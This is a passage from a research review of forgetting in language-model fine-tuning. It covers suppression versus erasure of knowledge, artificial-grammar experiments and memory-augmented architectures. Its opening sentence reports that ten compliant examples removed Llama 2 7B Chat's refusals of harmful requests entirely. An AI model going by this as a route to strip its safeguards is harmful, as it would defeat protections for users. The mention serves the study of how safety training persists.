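In a separate test of safety training, ten examples of an assistant that obeys every request lowered Llama 2 7B Chat's score for refusing harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals raised it back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of suppression, because ten refusals might be enough to teach a model to refuse even if it had never learned to.

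In the experiments on invented people, freezing the model's bottom layers while it learned the new facts was the most effective remedy that used no old data.

| Training on the new people | Accuracy on old people (%) | Accuracy on new people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| Bottom 7 layers frozen, stopped early | 44.2 | 99.9 |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9 | 99.9 |
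| Replay of 50% of the old data | 80.6 | 99.9 |

Freezing layers helps less when the new task requires new facts. After Llama 3 8B Instruct had trained on eight instruction tasks in turn, its average score was 47.4 with ordinary tuning and 53.2 with the bottom three layers frozen. But when the same model was fine-tuned to change individual facts, freezing three layers lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 53.8%.

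The team's theory is that the new training changes the weights in directions that leave the old information intact. Suppose a layer computes WX from its input X, and tuning adds ΔW to its weights. If WᵀΔW = 0, then

(WX)ᵀ(ΔW X) = XᵀWᵀΔW X = 0

so the change in the output is at right angles to the old output, which survives as a separate component. Measurements on the trained model partly support this. After the first 150 updates, changes to the bottom layers were nearly orthogonal to those made while the model learned to answer questions about the old people. During the first 150, however, the weights moved in nearly the same directions as in that earlier stage. The theory therefore fits the later training better than the sudden drop it was meant to explain.

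### A grammar with half its rules deleted

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured separately when a model stops using a rule and when it stops understanding that rule. Their training data came from an artificial grammar that produces sequences of 16 tokens. Each sequence starts as one of 24 symbols. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols from the level below, and the process repeats for each new symbol until the fourth level produces the tokens. Every symbol has six possible pairs, which act as synonyms. No pair belongs to two symbols, so each sequence has only one reading. The grammar allows 24 × 6¹⁵ sequences, or about 11 trillion.

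A transformer with 12.6 million parameters learned this grammar from a million batches of fresh sequences. The team then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and continued training on sequences generated by the remaining rules, without replay. Only one in 32,768 of the old sequences was still valid, and the model had no new rules to learn.

They followed three measures during tuning:

- **Use of deleted rules.** The team parsed sequences written by the model and counted how often it used a deleted rule. The share began at one half.
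- **Internal representation.** They replaced one pair in a sequence with a deleted synonym and compared the model's hidden states before and after. A similarity of 1 means that the model treats the two pairs as equivalent.
- **Loss on the last token.** They measured this on sequences built only from kept rules, on sequences built only from deleted rules, and on sequences in which deleted rules appeared in the context but kept rules determined the last token.

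Soon the model almost never used the deleted rules, and its loss on sequences built from them rose at the same time, but the similarity of its hidden states stayed close to 1. When deleted rules appeared only in the context, its loss first fell and then stayed close to the best possible value, so it could still process them. The similarity fell and this loss rose at about the same time, but only after orders of magnitude more tuning.

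Between these two points, the model predicts most of its old text badly but can still interpret it.

Prompting did not restore the deleted rules. When the team gave the model the first half of a sequence written partly with deleted rules, the model usually interpreted it correctly but continued with kept rules. This supports the earlier argument that a change in the model's inference about the source cannot explain a lasting rise in loss. The prompt contained clear evidence of the old source, yet the model did not return to its old predictions.

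### Why one change is fast and the other slow

Luo and colleagues attribute the fast change to a consistent push from the training data and the slow one to random noise. Each update uses a small sample of sequences, so it differs somewhat from the average update. Their optimiser, Adam, makes each weight's step about as large as the learning rate η. If t steps all go the same way, the weight moves a distance of about ηt. If their directions are random, it moves only about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore

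t ∝ 1/η for a consistent push, and t ∝ 1/η² for random noise

In tests at three learning rates (η) spanning a factor of ten, the time until the model stopped using deleted rules scaled as 1/η, while the time until its representations degraded scaled as 1/η². At a tenth of the learning rate, the model therefore takes ten times as long to stop using the rules, and its representations take a hundred times as long to degrade. For the same progress on the new behaviour, measured as learning rate times training time (ηt), the lower rate reduces random drift in the representations by a factor of about three. This suggests one reason why gentler tuning often causes less forgetting.

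Two further tests support the explanation. In the first, the team changed the loss so that training stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. Use of deleted rules levelled off at a small value, but the representations degraded on the same schedule. In the second, the team penalised the weights for moving away from their pretrained values during tuning. The model stopped using deleted rules just as quickly, but a strong enough penalty preserved its representations for the whole run. Such a penalty can therefore protect stored knowledge without protecting test scores, which depend on behaviour.

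The team also retrained tuned models on the full grammar. For all but the bottom level of rules, a model that had suppressed the rules but kept its representations relearned them faster than a new model learned them. The bottom-level rules took longer than in a new model, because training first had to undo the suppression. Relearning also slowed down before the representations showed any damage. Slow relearning can therefore come from deep suppression alone, which weakens the case for erasure in the released models that Li and colleagues retrained on ordinary text. (The relearning test used a single run.)

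### The same test with English and French

To see whether natural language behaves the same way, Luo and colleagues trained a 34-million-parameter model on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences, then tuned it on English only. The model stopped writing French well before step 100. Its representations of French began to degrade after about step 100, when it became worse at distinguishing real French sentences from scrambled ones.

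A retraining test gave similar timing. A model tuned for 100 steps regained its French almost immediately once its training included bilingual text again. After 1,000 steps of tuning, it needed nearly as much training to relearn French as a model trained only on English needed to learn it. Results were similar for an English–Turkish pair.

The slower change, in which representations degrade, still began after only about 3 million tokens of tuning, because each step covered about 33,000 tokens. The team found a similar separation only "in limited cases" in two released coding models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, tuned to use a single formatting style.

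### Forgetting that partly reverses itself

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* reports that continued training on new facts brought back some of the old ones. A small transformer first learned facts about two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each attribute, the researchers assigned half of the possible answers to each group. They then trained the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

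Recall of group A collapsed to 12% within about 50 steps, partly recovered even though the model never saw group A again, and then declined slowly. In a version of the model with added feed-forward layers, recall fell to 53%, returned to 93% and later declined to 75%. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly without collapsing.

Even at the 12% low point, the model ranked the correct answer first among the answers in group A's half for 86% of the old facts. It would therefore have scored at least 86% on a multiple-choice test whose options all came from that half, even though its answers to open questions would have suggested that it had lost most of its knowledge.

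The team explains the collapse with a small network that stores facts. Each fact i has a key

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

where μ is a vector common to all facts, eᵢ is specific to the fact, and α sets how much the keys share. The first layer turns the key into a hidden state hᵢ = W₁kᵢ. The network then rescales this state to a fixed length, a step called normalisation that transformers also use, and a second layer reads out the answer.

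Training on a new fact b also moves the hidden state of an old fact a, in proportion to the overlap between their keys. The specific parts of different keys are nearly unrelated, so the overlap is about α for every pair. The old states therefore all move in nearly the same way:

dhₐ/dt ≈ −α δ̄

Here δ̄ is the average error on the new facts. Because all the new answers lie in one half of the vocabulary, this common shift makes that half more likely for every fact and the other half less likely. The old states keep their positions relative to one another. At the low point, the small network recalled 17% of group A's facts, but removing the shared part of the change to W₁ raised this to 100%.

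### Why the shift reverses and the erosion does not

Normalisation rescales a hidden state to a fixed length, so when the shared part grows, the fact-specific part shrinks. Suppose the specific part has length 3 and tuning adds a shared shift of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length is then 5, so after rescaling, the specific part is 0.6 of its former size.

Early in tuning, this helps the model with the new facts, because their specific parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the facts individually, the shift weakens correct answers instead, and training starts to reduce it. If s is the size of the shift and σ the size of the specific part, then

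ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

where d is the number of dimensions. The term γ_sh measures how strongly the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, and γ_ind measures the same for the specific parts. At first γ_ind is negative and the shift grows. When γ_ind turns positive, it pulls the shift back. Without normalisation, the equation becomes ds/dt = αγ_sh. Since γ_sh soon falls to about zero, nothing reverses the shift and the collapse is permanent.

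The slow erosion comes from small overlaps between the specific parts of the keys. These overlaps shift each old fact in a different direction, and nothing in the equations reverses these shifts, so the damage accumulates as long as the model makes errors on the new facts. When the network got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer for the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer for a random new fact.

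This resembles the interference that Kaplan and colleagues found between similar place names. A common shift that training later reverses may also explain why random identifiers did so little damage in their experiment.

Replay mainly protects against the shift. Replaying 16 of the small network's 128 old facts raised the lowest recall of the other 112 from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%. This supports the earlier inference from Bethune and colleagues' results that a little replay protects something more general than individual facts.

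### The test in a pretrained model

The team then looked for the shift in OLMo 2 1B, a model trained on real text. They tracked 422 facts, of which the model recalled 87% before tuning. They taught it either facts about invented people or the manufacturers of real products it did not know. None of the new answers began with the same token as an old one.

If a common shift hides the old facts, it should dominate the change that tuning makes to each weight matrix. The team therefore removed the largest single direction of that change from each matrix and retested the model. The table gives the percentage of facts recalled.

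| New facts | Step | Old facts, tuned | Old facts, direction removed | New facts, tuned | New facts, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect on recall of the old facts. The edit that restored recall also moves the weights partway back to the base model, which would normally make the recovery hard to interpret. But the removed direction held only about 15% of the squared size of a typical weight change, so the remaining 85% had erased few of the old facts.

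The model partly recovered old facts during training only when the new facts were about invented people. The team thinks this didn't happen with products because a product's type hints at its manufacturer, so the shared direction stays useful and training never removes it. This explanation is less certain than the effect of the edit, because the two sets of facts also differ in other ways.

Tuning also raised the model's loss on a sample of ordinary text, and removing the same directions kept that loss close to its original value. At least in this model, one edit could reverse the change that caused much of the rise in loss and much of the lost recall.

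### When the text stays likely but the answers go

Answers can also get worse without a matching rise in loss. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3 models invented facts one at a time. For each fact, some models trained on the same statement repeatedly and others on 24 varied examples, including paraphrases and questions. After 20 facts, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19, compared with 46% for one trained on varied examples.

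In a second experiment, the model learned one fact and then ten more. Its final accuracy on the first fact depended mainly on how it learned the later ten. If it learned them from repeated statements, accuracy on the first fact ended at 8 to 9%, whichever way the model had learned that fact. If it learned them from varied examples, accuracy ended at 44 to 48%.

In 54 cases from the models trained on repeated statements, the model no longer answered any question about a fact correctly. Yet half of these cases kept at least 69% of the original gain in the log probability of a sentence stating the fact. Loss on that sentence would suggest that the model retained some information about the fact that its answers no longer showed. The remaining gain could partly reflect familiar wording, so it does not prove that the model could use the fact again.

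### Where the explanations differ

Zheng and colleagues, Luo and colleagues and *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* all describe a fast loss of access followed by slower damage, but they explain the fast loss differently. A shift towards new answers does not easily explain the collapse in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, because the attributes of the old and new people came from the same lists. In the later experiment, new answers from both halves of the vocabulary produced no collapse. Zheng and colleagues' model had learned the biographies and the question format in separate stages, which may have made the format easier to disrupt.

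The explanations of the slow damage also conflict. Luo and colleagues attribute it to random noise, which continues after the model has fitted the new data. The shared-keys account attributes it to errors on new facts that resemble old ones, so the damage should stop when those errors disappear. Varying the learning rate could help distinguish the two. At a tenth of the learning rate, the damage should take a hundred times as long if noise causes it, but only about ten times as long if consistent interference does.

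### How far this applies to instruction tuning

Instruction tuning resembles the grammar experiment in one respect. A base model can continue text in many styles, and tuning trains it to write in only a few of them. The model should then assign lower probability to other styles well before it loses the ability to process them, which would raise its loss on web text without a matching decline in knowledge.

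But instruction tuning also adds material, such as a conversation format and some new facts. When Luo and colleagues replaced one level of rules instead of deleting some, the model first lost some of the grammar's structure, then slowly relearned it under the new rules. Fast suppression and slow drift may therefore separate cleanly only in the part of instruction tuning that narrows what a model writes.

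It is also unclear whether ordinary instruction tuning ends before the slow damage begins. Tibrewal and colleagues tuned their models on 230 million tokens, far more than the 3 million after which the bilingual model's French began to degrade. However, the bilingual model's tuning data contained no French, whereas English dialogue shares much of the vocabulary, grammar and knowledge found in web pages.

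The Llama 2 experiment by Zhang, Cao and colleagues is closer to ordinary practice. Retraining restored test scores only when it was done early in instruction tuning, which gives some support for the same order of events. But text prediction recovered even late in tuning, so the lasting damage there cannot have been a general loss of the ability to process web text.

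## Models that keep memory separate from the backbone

The artificial experiments used ordinary transformers, in which the same weights hold facts and shape the style of the output. Tibrewal and colleagues suggest that a separate memory can hold the facts while the backbone adapts. Several other teams have built models with a separate memory, but the models differ in which parts training can change, which limits the evidence each provides about whether the memory and backbone can take on these separate roles.

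### A frozen backbone with a trained memory

*MemSFT* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) and *Memory Decoder at Scale* (Wei, Cao et al., 2026) leave the backbone's weights unchanged and train a second language model to work beside it. Both papers call this model a memory because it learns to imitate a retriever, a program that looks up similar passages in a body of text.

To build the retriever, the teams run a language model over the text and store its internal state at each position together with the token that came next. Given a new context c, the retriever finds the stored states closest to the current one, and each of these neighbours votes for its own next token:

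p_ret(y | c) ∝ Σᵢ 1[xᵢ = y] · exp(−dᵢ/τ)

Here xᵢ is the token that followed neighbour i, dᵢ is the neighbour's distance, and τ sets how quickly votes lose weight with distance. With τ = 1, two neighbours at distance 1 that vote for "kinase" and one at distance 2 that votes for "protein" give "kinase" a probability of 0.84. The memory then trains on the loss

β KL(p_ret‖p_mem) + (1 − β)(−log p_mem(x | c))

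The first term rewards the memory for matching the retriever's whole distribution, and the second for predicting the actual next token x. After training, the memory makes these predictions without lookup. In one check, Wei and colleagues found that the memory's most likely token matched the retriever's in 87% of cases.

When the combined system writes, both models read the same text and the system mixes their predictions:

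p(y | c) = (1 − λ) p_base(y | c) + λ p_mem(y | c)

Wei and colleagues use one value of λ throughout a task. Wang and colleagues train a small network, the router, to choose λ for each token. They train it on a mixture of domain and general examples, with an extra loss term that pushes λ up on domain examples and down on general ones.

Wang and colleagues started with instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, so their results concern later specialisation. They compared their method with full tuning, which changes every weight, and with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The general score in the table averages results on five benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and instruction following.

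| Method | Biology, 14B | General | Biology, 32B | General | Law, 14B | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.64 | 83.22 | 6.25 | 85.39 | 49.83 | 83.22 |
| Full tuning | 41.16 | 51.83 | 43.75 | 59.81 | 55.03 | 72.96 |
| LoRA | 32.07 | 73.61 | 41.36 | 81.65 | 56.45 | 69.71 |
| MemSFT | 42.92 | 83.62 | 42.82 | 85.33 | 56.47 | 83.79 |

MemSFT learned about as much as full tuning or more, while barely lowering the general score. The biology tasks are an extreme case because they consist largely of DNA, RNA and protein sequences. Full tuning on them lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score for following explicit instructions from 85.7 to 18.9.

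The router accounts for much of this result. When the team replaced it with a constant λ of 0.1, the general score stayed at 83.21 but the biology score was only 6.28. With λ at 0.7, biology rose to 29.65 and the general score fell by 39 points to 44.34. The backbone's weights were identical in both cases, so the general score fell because the memory's predictions hid general abilities that the backbone still had.

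The mixing formula also limits how much text prediction can worsen, wherever the system stores its facts. The combined probability of any token is at least (1 − λ) times the backbone's, so the loss on that token can rise by at most −log(1 − λ). That is 0.11 nats when λ is 0.1 and 1.20 nats when λ is 0.7.

### What the memory contributes

Wei and colleagues raised the average score of Qwen3 base models by 9 to 10 points by attaching memories of 1.7 billion parameters for biology, law and finance. To find out how much of the gain came from imitating the retriever, they also attached a model of the same size, trained on the same text with the same amount of computation, but by ordinary next-token prediction.

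| Attached model | Biology, 1.7B backbone | Biology, 8B backbone | Law, 1.7B backbone | Law, 8B backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.39 | 4.82 | 26.86 | 32.67 |
| Trained in the ordinary way | 13.00 | 11.31 | 29.10 | 37.98 |
| Trained to imitate the retriever | 23.21 | 20.02 | 30.78 | 41.91 |

The ordinary model did worse than the memory in all four comparisons, so the training objective matters. But attaching the ordinary model still produced about 43% of the memory's gain in biology and 57% in law. A good part of the benefit therefore comes from adding any second model trained on the domain.

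These memories store facts, but they are also complete language models. In Wei and colleagues' most striking result, Pythia-410M, a small base model, scores 37.34 on 17 benchmarks when paired with a 6.9-billion-parameter memory, slightly above the 37.24 of Pythia-12B. That memory began as a copy of Pythia-6.9B, which scores 36.30 alone. Most of the pair's performance could therefore come from the memory working as an ordinary model.

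Neither study can test whether a memory protects the backbone's facts while the backbone is trained, because neither study updates the backbone's weights. With its weights unchanged, the backbone would keep those facts just as well without a memory.

### Training only a few memory slots

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) built memory into a 1.3-billion-parameter model by replacing one feed-forward layer with a table of a million slots, and pretrained the whole model. Each slot has a trainable key and value, and a token reads only the slots whose keys best match its query.

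To teach the model something new, they froze everything except the values of a few slots. They chose these slots for each batch by the score

c(i)/Σⱼ c(j) · log( (|B| + 1)/(nᵢ + 1) )

where c(i) counts how often the batch reads slot i, |B| is the number of background batches of pretraining text, and nᵢ is how many of those batches read the slot. With 1,000 background batches, the logarithm is 0 for a slot that all of them read and 4.6 for a slot that only nine read. Training therefore avoids slots that the model uses for text in general.

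The team taught the model 1,000 facts from the quiz dataset TriviaQA, one after another, and measured forgetting on a separate set of factual questions, NaturalQuestions. Scores on NaturalQuestions fell by 89% with full tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory updates. The model learned the new facts at least as well with sparse updates as with the other two methods.

The memory alone did not provide this protection. When Lin and colleagues tuned every weight of the same memory model, its loss on mathematics solutions rose to 3.87, while ordinary models that training had barely changed stayed near 1.5. Updating every memory slot that a batch read also caused more forgetting than updating only the selected slots. Tibrewal and colleagues also let the whole backbone change, so these results give some reason to doubt that a memory bank protects a model by its presence alone. The comparison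 is loose, however, because Lin and colleagues taught new facts, while UltraChat mainly teaches a conversational style.

Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, measured text prediction and factual recall. They added memory layers to Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, trained the new layers briefly on assistant answers, and then tuned the model on medical exam questions from MedMCQA. The table shows their perplexities on Wikipedia text as changes in loss.

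| Version | MedMCQA (%) | Change in Wikipedia loss (nats) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.4 | – | 25.6 |
| Full tuning | 39.8 | +0.36 | 16.3 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | +0.16 | 19.3 |
| Memory in place of feed-forward layers | 35.4 | +0.23 | 17.9 |
| Memory added to feed-forward layers | 36.9 | −0.03 | 25.2 |
| Memory added, with trainable strength | 37.8 | 0.00 | 22.3 |

With full tuning and LoRA, text prediction and factual recall got worse together, unlike in the memory model of Tibrewal and colleagues. They diverge in the opposite direction in the last row, where the loss is unchanged but TriviaQA accuracy is 3.3 points lower. That difference is less than twice the standard deviation between runs, so the experiment needs repeating. If the result holds, it is a case of rare facts disappearing without a visible effect on the average loss.

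The sparse versions also learned less about medicine, so part of their advantage may come from changing less. The memory versions in the table all choose slots using a rule based on KL divergence, which generally kept the loss lower than Lin and colleagues' rule but retained fewer TriviaQA answers. In an earlier study, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, the same team (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) found that the better rule depended on the dataset the model was learning.

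### Product-key memory in BERT

*Large Product Key Memory for Pretrained Language Models* (Kim and Jung, 2020) let the backbone adapt and compared a fixed memory with a trainable one. It added product-key memory to BERT, a model that is trained to predict hidden words in a passage and then fine-tuned separately for each task. Product-key memory splits each key in half so that a model can search a very large table quickly. Each of the two memory layers had 262,144 slots, almost exactly the number of vectors in Tibrewal and colleagues' bank.

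In the plain design, the memory replaced a feed-forward layer. This improved text prediction, lowering perplexity on a collection of books from 6.18 to 5.53. After fine-tuning, however, the model with memory had the same average as the model without it on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests (83.8), and a lower F1 score on SQuAD, a reading test (89.1 versus 89.8).

Kim and Jung blame what they call catastrophic drift. Each training step updates only the slots the model reads, while the rest of the model keeps changing. A slot that goes unread for a while no longer fits the layers around it, which makes the model even less likely to read it. In the lower memory layer, only 2.2% of slots were ever the best match for any token. Starting from an already trained BERT and adding the memory alongside the feed-forward layer raised this share to 98.2%, the GLUE average to 85.3, and the SQuAD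 score to 90.8.

Freezing the memory during fine-tuning mostly lowered scores, though it might have been expected to help if drift were the main problem. In the improved model, the grammatical judgement score fell from 64.1 to 61.6 and sentiment accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.3%, while the SQuAD score stayed at 90.8. Tibrewal and colleagues found no such decline when they froze their bank.

The studies test the memory in different ways, since Kim and Jung measured how well BERT learned each new task, not what it retained from pretraining. Even so, freezing hurt performance most on grammar, which suggests that their memory did more than hold facts. Drift between a memory and the layers that read it could also raise web-text loss without erasing anything, as in the earlier conjecture about routers.

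The nearest equivalent in an ordinary transformer is freezing feed-forward layers. Kaplan and colleagues' experiment shows that this can preserve old facts while another part of the model adapts.

### Switching a memory off

The memory and the backbone can have separate roles after tuning only if pretraining has already stored facts in the memory. Two recent designs provide evidence that pretraining can do this.

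*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) sorts web documents into clusters by topic and gives each cluster its own block of weights. A small model, the anchor, trains on every document, while each block trains only on documents from its cluster. This should leave common knowledge in the anchor and rare facts in the blocks. An ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model gave the correct atomic number 17% of the time for the elements that occur least often in the training text. Adding memory blocks equal to about 10% of its size raised this to 83%.

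*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduces Engram, a memory that uses the last two or three tokens as an address in a large table. The model fetches the vector stored there, scales it according to the context and adds it to the token's internal state. The main model has 26.7 billion parameters, 5.7 billion of them in the table. When the researchers switched the table off, scores on tests of factual knowledge fell to between 29% and 44% of their original values. Scores on reading comprehension, where the passage supplies the answer, fell only to between 81% and 93%.

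This is much better evidence of specialisation than any score from a model with its memory intact. Removing the table probably did not simply break the model, because the two kinds of test gave different results, although the researchers warn that the backbone had never trained without the table.

This does not show that the table stores the facts themselves. Engram adds its vectors at layers 2 and 15, and those added at layer 2 help the model recognise names of several words, such as "Diana, Princess of Wales". Without them, the backbone may still contain facts about Diana but fail to identify her as the subject of the question. A model of the same total size with no table also scored 48.8% on TriviaQA, against Engram's 50.7%, so ordinary layers can store much the same knowledge when training requires it.

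These tests used a pretrained model, so they do not show how instruction tuning affects the arrangement. *Tiny-Engram* (2026) applies supervised fine-tuning to language models with Engram tables, but it trains only the tables. The Qwen backbone stays frozen, so it has the same limitation as MemSFT.

### Tests that would establish a division of labour

The most direct test is to switch the memory off both before and after instruction tuning. Suppose a model answers 60% of factual questions with its memory on and 30% with it off. If the figures after tuning are 58% and 30%, the answers still depend on the memory. If they are 58% and 50%, the backbone can now supply most of them. The test should also include reading questions, as the Engram experiment did, to detect general damage from switching the memory off. Engram made these measurements before instruction tuning, and Pouransari and colleagues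 report preliminary results from blocking their memories. None of these studies compares results before and after instruction tuning.

Swapping banks would give stronger evidence because it can change an answer rather than only destroy it. A researcher could take two copies of a model and teach them different birthplaces for the same invented people. Lin and colleagues' method would suit this because it changes only memory values, which confines the new facts to known slots. The researcher would then instruction-tune both backbones and swap the banks. If each model then gave the other's birthplaces, the facts would have stayed in the banks and remained usable while the backbones adapted. No one in these studies has tried this. Wang and colleagues and Wei and colleagues do move memories between backbones, but their memories connect to the backbones only through output probabilities, and the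 backbones are frozen.

Pairing the tuned bank with the original backbone would show which part causes the rise in web-text loss. In Tibrewal and colleagues' frozen-bank setting, the bank doesn't change during tuning, so the useful test is to swap the routers and reading matrices instead. Restoring their pretrained versions in the tuned model should lower the loss if tuning had only impaired retrieval of the stored vectors. If the loss stayed high, the result would be ambiguous, because the tuned backbone may no longer work with the old routers. None of these studies reports such a swap.

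The memory model may have lost more web-text prediction only because it adapted further to the dialogue data. A fair test would compare it with the dense baseline at the same loss on held-out dialogue, where most of its extra web-text loss should disappear if this explanation is right. Researchers have matched learning in this way when comparing optimisers, but not when comparing a memory model with a dense one after instruction tuning. The Engram experiments matched pretraining loss instead. An Engram model and a model without a memory table, both with a loss of 1.63, received the same further training on long documents. On a test of finding several items in a long text, the Engram model then scored 97.0 and the other scored 84.2. Models with equal pretraining loss can therefore perform differently after the same further training, and the same could be true of models with equal dialogue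 loss.

The remaining test is to split the rise in loss by type of token. If a share f of tokens states facts, then

ΔL = f·ΔL_fact + (1 − f)·ΔL_other

Suppose f is 5%. If the bank protected facts completely, ΔL_fact would be about zero, and loss on the other tokens would have to rise by an average of 0.43 nats to produce the overall rise of 0.41. If loss on factual tokens rose at least as much as loss on the others, the bank would not have preserved the model's ability to predict facts in web text, regardless of its test scores.

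Existing work comes close to this measurement but does not make it. In one answer that Wang and colleagues examined, the router gave the memory an average weight of 0.20 on function words, 0.43 on domain terms and 0.99 on the numbers of a geological profile. Wei and colleagues found that their memory gave many names and attributes in a passage a higher probability than the backbone did. Both results describe how a system uses its memory, not how tuning changes the loss. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) breaks forgetting down by token and traces it to the output vectors of tokens that never occur in the tuning data. But such a token can be a rare name or a piece of web formatting, so this breakdown does not separate facts from style.
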